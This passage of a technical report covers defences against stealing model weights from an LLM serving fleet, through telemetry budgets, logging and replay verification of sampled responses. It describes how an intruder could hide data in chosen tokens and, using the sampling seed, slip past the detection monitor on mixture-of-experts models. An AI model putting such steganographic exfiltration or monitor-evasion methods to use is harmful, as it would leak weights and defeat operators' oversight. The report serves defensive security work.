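*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) applied similar reasoning to DNS. As Ozery and colleagues describe it, the method compresses the names, timing and types of each machine's daily queries to a domain, and uses the smallest result as an upper bound on the amount of hidden data. The bound works because the number of possible short files is limited. If a day's queries compress to 1,000 bits, they are one of at most about 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible streams, so they can't carry much more than 1,000 bits. But this method measures the queries only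 after a machine has sent them, whereas a filter enforces its limit before the records leave.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that a guard handling complex data can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels, because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in valid data. Thiergart and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring for steganography and unusual traffic, but only as a supplement to their bandwidth limit.

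### Encrypted fields and new software versions

A filter can't check data against a schema if it can't read the data. NIST's catalogue recommends decrypting encrypted data, blocking it or ending the connection, and treating any encoding the filter doesn't recognize the same way. For telemetry, encryption between the host and the filter should end at the filter, and the schema shouldn't include encrypted fields.

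The hosts can also send uncompressed records to the filter, since 131 kilobytes per second from each host is a light load for an internal network. The filter can compress the new records before sending them out.

Some diagnostic data, such as crash dumps, will never fit a fixed format, so it has to stay inside the system. Having a person inspect it before release isn't a good substitute. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the data becomes longer or more frequent.

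New software versions cause a more frequent problem, because they add messages and rename measurements. An outdated filter labels the new messages "other," so engineers outside know least about a release just after it goes live, when faults are most likely. The operator should therefore build and review the new schema along with the software. During the changeover, the filter has to accept both versions. If that doubles the number of templates from 500 to 1,000, each record needs one more bit, which adds 108 MB a day across the fleet before sampling.

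A more serious risk is that someone adds a free-text field to solve an urgent problem and never removes it. A 200-character field that only 1% of records could use would still add an average of 13 bits per record and nearly double the total. Schema changes should need two approvals, as exceptions to the byte limit do, and temporary fields should expire automatically.

### Protecting the filter

An intruder could exploit a flaw in the filter's code, just as in the aggregator's. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a paper from the US defense research agency DARPA, Bratus warns that errors in software that receives and validates data create vulnerabilities. Bratus recommends describing a format exactly, down to the transmitted bytes, and generating the validation code automatically from that description.

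Telemetry suits this approach because the operator controls the software at both ends. The hosts can send short binary records with every field at a fixed position, instead of JSON with nested fields of any length. The filter then only has to check that a few numbers are within their permitted ranges. Translating the original log lines into this form is harder, but the code that does it can run on the hosts, where a flaw gives the intruder nothing they don't already have.

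NIST goes further and calls for independent filters with different code and libraries, so that one flaw can't defeat both. A second program that checks a few fixed-length numbers is easy to write and maintain, but a second full log parser would take a lot of work and add many flaws of its own.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends removing any software a guard doesn't need and never changing its configuration while it is running. For components that process complex data, it also recommends resetting them between sessions, which makes it harder for an intruder to stay. Developers may have to build much of this themselves, because ordinary commercial products generally lack the more advanced filtering functions of guards, according to NIST.

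If an intruder takes over the filter anyway, the limit of 16.7 bits per record no longer applies, and only the byte limit remains.

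## Records that security itself requires

Every method of shrinking telemetry also removes evidence. If only one trace in 100,000 leaves the boundary, engineers outside will almost certainly never see the requests an intruder used to break in. A filter that replaces unfamiliar messages with "other" may hide the first sign of a fault or an attack. An operator could cut telemetry so far that a theft would take a year but go unnoticed the whole time.

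Most of the records that security and the law require are compatible with an egress cap, which limits what leaves the network but not what the operator records inside it. These records can stay inside the network or come from the gateway, which already has the text.

### Minimum records by purpose

The table lists the least an operator needs for each purpose. The volumes are estimates for the example deployment.

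| Purpose | Minimum record | Main author | What has to leave the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating intrusions | Logins, program starts, software changes, network connections | Hosts, login servers and switches | Alerts |
| Finding misuse | Prompt, response and account | Gateway | Flags on hidden reasoning, 1.4 MB a day |
| Billing | Account, model and token counts | Gateway | Totals of reasoning tokens, 4 MB a day |
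| Legal record-keeping | Events in high-risk uses | Customer's own system or the gateway | Usually nothing |
| Checking that responses are genuine | Prompt, response, random seed, settings, model and code versions | Gateway | Verdicts, 3 KB a day |

An intruder who controls a host can stop it from reporting security events, but can't take back the records it has already sent. Hosts should therefore send these events to the inner store immediately instead of in batches, so that the store has some record of the break-in. Login servers and network switches supply a second set of records that the host doesn't control.

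Security records also have to be kept for longer than a slow theft takes. Under a budget of 2 GB a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 500 days, and investigators will want records from the first day. Microsoft lacked such records in the Storm-0558 case. Storage is a weak reason to delete them sooner. If each host writes 50 MB of security events a day, 500 days of events across all hosts take up 25 TB, or 1.25 TB with 20-fold compression.

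Misuse monitoring mostly uses text the gateway already has. Hidden reasoning is the exception, but a program inside the boundary can scan it and send out a flag. If the program flags one request in 10,000 and each flag takes 16 bytes, the flags total 1.4 MB a day. Reviewers can then read the flagged reasoning inside the boundary.

For billing, the gateway can count every token except those in hidden reasoning. An invoice needs only a total, so one 4-byte number per customer per day is enough. For a million customers, that is 4 MB a day.

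### Legal logging duties

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires AI systems to keep logs, but its logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

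The logging duty is loosely worded. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Only remote biometric identification has a specific list of what to record. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to a guide from aai-institute. That duty is in the same chapter as Article 12 and starts on the same dates.

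None of this requires a serving host to send logs across the boundary. The duties apply to high-risk systems, and a general chat service isn't one merely because it runs on a powerful model. When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, the relevant events mostly happen in the bank's software, and the gateway can record the model's part. The details could still change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had finished only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

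A regulator's request for records is harder to plan for. The amended act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market regulator, which can ask the developer for them. If the requested information is in the inner store, sending it out should count as an exception under the telemetry budget and require the usual approvals.

### Checking responses by replay

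Checking that responses are genuine is the most demanding of the five purposes, because it needs the full text and fails if an intruder can alter that text.

Rinberg and colleagues' method re-runs a sample of recorded responses on a trusted server. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. A trusted server with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, and in practice over 98% match. The rest differ because computers round as they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the result. That order depends on the chip and on how many requests the host is handling at once.

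The trusted server reads the prompt and the recorded response in a single pass and gets the model's probabilities at every position. This is faster than generating the response again, and one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison for later tokens. The server then uses a score to estimate how likely it is that rounding alone led to each recorded token. *DiFR* also describes this score, as a way for customers to check that a company is running the model it advertises.

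Each token is classed as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Otherwise it is suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices (eight in the main results) and dangerous if it wasn't. As with telemetry fields, the number of accepted values limits how much data can be hidden. A position where the server would accept either of two tokens as safe can carry one bit, and a suspicious token can carry up to three bits.

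Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the limit was less than 0.5% of what the responses could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. The earlier estimate of 8.6 GB a day for the example deployment uses this figure. It is an upper bound that assumes the thief's accomplice knows the seed and has the model's exact probabilities, so real thefts would probably be slower.

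The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate of less than 0.01%, while a summary that the researchers posted online gives about 0.01%. The two are compatible, and 0.01% is the safer figure for planning. The rate is per token and counts only genuine tokens that the server classes as dangerous. If the example fleet re-ran one response in 1,000, the server would check 432 million tokens a day and wrongly class about 43,000 of them as dangerous. That many errors would be workable for limiting hidden data, but too many to treat each error as an alarm.

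### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to turn these token scores into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr supplied a rule in October 2026, in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They count whole responses instead of tokens, and look at how close the two tokens were in each mismatch, because rounding can easily reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens but rarely does so when one is clearly ahead.

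The rule works in four steps:

1. Use 125 responses from a period when the host is known to be clean to set seven thresholds for how clear a winner was. The lowest threshold counts every mismatch.
2. Use another 125 clean responses to estimate how often an honest response contains a mismatch above each threshold, erring on the high side.
3. Give each threshold a score of 1. After every checked response, raise the score if the response contained such a mismatch and lower it if it didn't.
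4. Raise an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

The update multiplies each score by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is the estimated honest rate, and λ is the step size. The monitor sets λ using only earlier responses, and keeps it at zero unless mismatches have been more common than q. If q is 10%, a response with a mismatch can multiply the score by at most 5.5, and one without can at most halve it. Five mismatching responses in a row at the start would be enough to trigger an alarm.

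On honest traffic, the expected score never rises above its starting value of 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Adding 0.5% for the possibility that step 2 underestimated the honest rates brings the total false alarm risk to at most 1%. With a separate monitor for each of 1,000 hosts, the operator should expect at most ten false alarms over the monitors' lifetime. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those of the clean period, so a new software release may require a new calibration.

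The table gives the results for four models. Each test simulated 1,000 sequences of 250 checked responses. The leak rates in the last column are estimates that apply the highest tested rate to the example fleet.

| Model | Median checks to catch a thief without the seed | Caught with the seed, lowest leak rate | Middle rate | Highest rate | Highest rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% | 1.9 GB per day |
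| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2.5 GB per day |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 GB per day |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 GB per day |

The monitor caught every simulated thief who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token. It missed all of those thieves, because they chose only tokens near the top of the model's list, and it went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences. Such a high rate is expected, because a sequence of 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so a per-token false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce around seven false alarms.

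A thief who knows the seed can work out where the top two tokens are nearly tied and hide data only there. This attack defeated the monitor on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models tested, possibly because rounding changes which part they use. The researchers treat that explanation as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to isolate the cause. It still matters because many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1, use this design.

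At the 1.6 GB a day that could leak undetected from Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing 1 TB of uncompressed weights would take about 20 months, or 38 days with 16-fold compression. A different way of hiding the data might carry more, up to the ceiling of 8.6 GB. A telemetry budget of 2 GB a day is no longer small compared with either figure. Added to the 1.6 GB, it would more than double the undetected leak and cut the compressed theft to 17 days.

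### Keeping the seed from the host

The difference between the two kinds of thief makes the seed worth protecting, but a serving host normally needs it to pick tokens. A separate machine inside the boundary could pick them instead, using the most likely candidates and their probabilities, sent by the host. With 50 candidates per token at 6 bytes each, each host would send 1.5 MB per second, which an internal network can easily handle. The bigger problem is that every token would require a network round trip, which would slow the service.

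The thief's accomplice also needs information to decode the hidden data. The tested attacks assumed that the developer's API returns the probabilities of the top candidate tokens with each response. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that Anthropic's main interface has no field for them, that OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. But if a host logs token probabilities or seeds and the logs leave the boundary, anyone who can read them can get what the API doesn't return, so hosts should keep both out of exported records. Even then, a thief could use a slower code that works from the text alone.

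### Who should write the record

Replay can detect a dishonest host only if the record shows what the user actually received, so the host shouldn't be the only party writing that record. Both research teams assume the intruder can't touch the records.

The gateway can meet most of that assumption. It has the prompt and the delivered response, and it can choose the seed and settings and send them to the host with the request. The whole record then exists outside the boundary and uses none of the egress budget. The verifying server has to be inside because it holds a copy of the weights, but the records only have to travel inward. Re-running one request in 1,000 would require sending in 36 GB a day and at most about one extra host's worth of computing.

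Hidden reasoning complicates this arrangement because the response depends on reasoning that the gateway never receives. The host has to supply that reasoning before it can know which requests the verifier will pick. The verifier can check the reasoning tokens too, so false reasoning would show up as mismatches. At 5,000 tokens per request, an inner recorder needs 720 GB to store one hour of reasoning, and it can delete whatever the verifier doesn't select.

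An intruder who controls both a host and the gateway could still defeat the check. A passive tap on the link between them could keep a separate fingerprint of every response to compare with the gateway's record.

*TOPLOC* proposes another kind of record, a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing the underlying values directly would take 262 KB. In tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But it is poorly suited to export, because a 500-token response would need about 4 KB of fingerprints, twice the size of its text, and the example fleet would produce 3.5 TB a day. It also addresses a somewhat different problem, because a host that runs the right model but picks tokens dishonestly would still produce genuine calculations for those tokens.

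### Making tampering visible

Someone could change a correct record later, so operators need a way to detect changes. They can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a record of any size into a hash of fixed length, often 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

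hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and h is the value stored with each record. If someone changes record 500, the hash of that record and of every later one changes. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. But checking one old record means working through all the records that follow it.

A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking a single record. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, covers every record. To prove that one record belongs to the tree, the operator needs only the neighboring hash at each level. For the example's 864 million daily requests, the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

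Rinberg and colleagues suggest one such tree for requests and responses and another for model versions, so that the verifier also knows which weights it should be using. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Other systems would keep the hashes they see and periodically check that the trees still contain them. An intruder who wanted to change past records would have to alter all those copies too.

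Copies of the roots are most useful on the other side of the boundary from the log. The gateway log's roots travel inward and use no egress. The inner store's roots travel outward, and one 32-byte root a minute comes to 46 KB a day. An intruder who took over the store and replaced every root with stolen data would need more than 50,000 years to send out 1 TB. A single false root could contain an encryption key, though, so the store shouldn't hold keys to anything else.

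Neither structure shows that a record was true when the host wrote it. An intruder can also change records written since the last exported root, which is a reason to export roots every minute rather than every day. Comparing the tree's size with the gateway's request count can reveal missing records. The verifier should pick its sample only after it has the root for that period, so nobody can correct the chosen records before it reads them.

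### Sending out only a verdict

The verifying server is also a target, since it holds the weights and processes text that strangers wrote. But it needs to send very little, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything except its decision.

With one pass-or-fail bit per host per hour, the example fleet would send 24,000 bits a day, or 3 KB. That is too little to carry model weights, but each hour's 1,000 bits could hold several keys if the verifier were compromised. Any false "fail" would prompt an investigation, so an intruder couldn't use the channel often without drawing attention.

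These verdicts, the misuse flags, the billing totals and the roots together take up about 5.5 MB a day, less than 0.3% of the 2 GB budget. Intrusion alerts need more space, and the budget already includes 300 MB for them.

A host that fails verification may have an intruder, a faulty chip or the wrong software version, and investigators can't tell which from the verdict alone. They have to examine the mismatches inside the boundary. Meanwhile, the operator can take the host out of service. If the suspicious responses all went to a few accounts, the operator can slow those accounts down. A stricter design would hold each response until the verifier approves it, but the verifier would have to check every response instead of a sample, and users would wait longer.

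### Privacy and retention

Records that prove a response was genuine also contain what people typed, which may include medical questions, legal problems or a company's source code. Keeping every prompt and response in the example for six months would take about 6.5 petabytes. That archive would attract even thieves with no interest in model weights. The EU's data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose.

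Replay itself requires most of the text only briefly. Once the verifier has chosen its sample, the operator can delete the verification copies of all the other requests, perhaps after a day. The main reason to keep more is that an intrusion may come to light months later, and investigators may want to re-check what the compromised host sent out. Keeping a random one in 1,000 requests for 500 days would allow that. It would take 18 TB of storage and expose a thousandth of the conversations. The operator would also have to keep the old model and software versions, since a record can't be replayed on a different model.

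Deleting text is compatible with a log that nobody can alter, because the tree needs only the hashes. The operator can delete a prompt and leave its hash in place, and every other record can still be verified. The hash of a short or predictable prompt could reveal the prompt, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value along with the text.

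Staff rarely need names to look for theft. Rinberg and colleagues suggest replacing each account name with a code generated from a secret key that changes regularly, and counting suspicious tokens under each code. Staff would look more closely only when a count passed a set limit. Changing the key more often protects users better but makes slow theft harder to follow, since the same account would appear under a new code after each change. Counting by host avoids that problem. A serving host has no privacy to protect, so its totals can run for as long as the operator keeps records.
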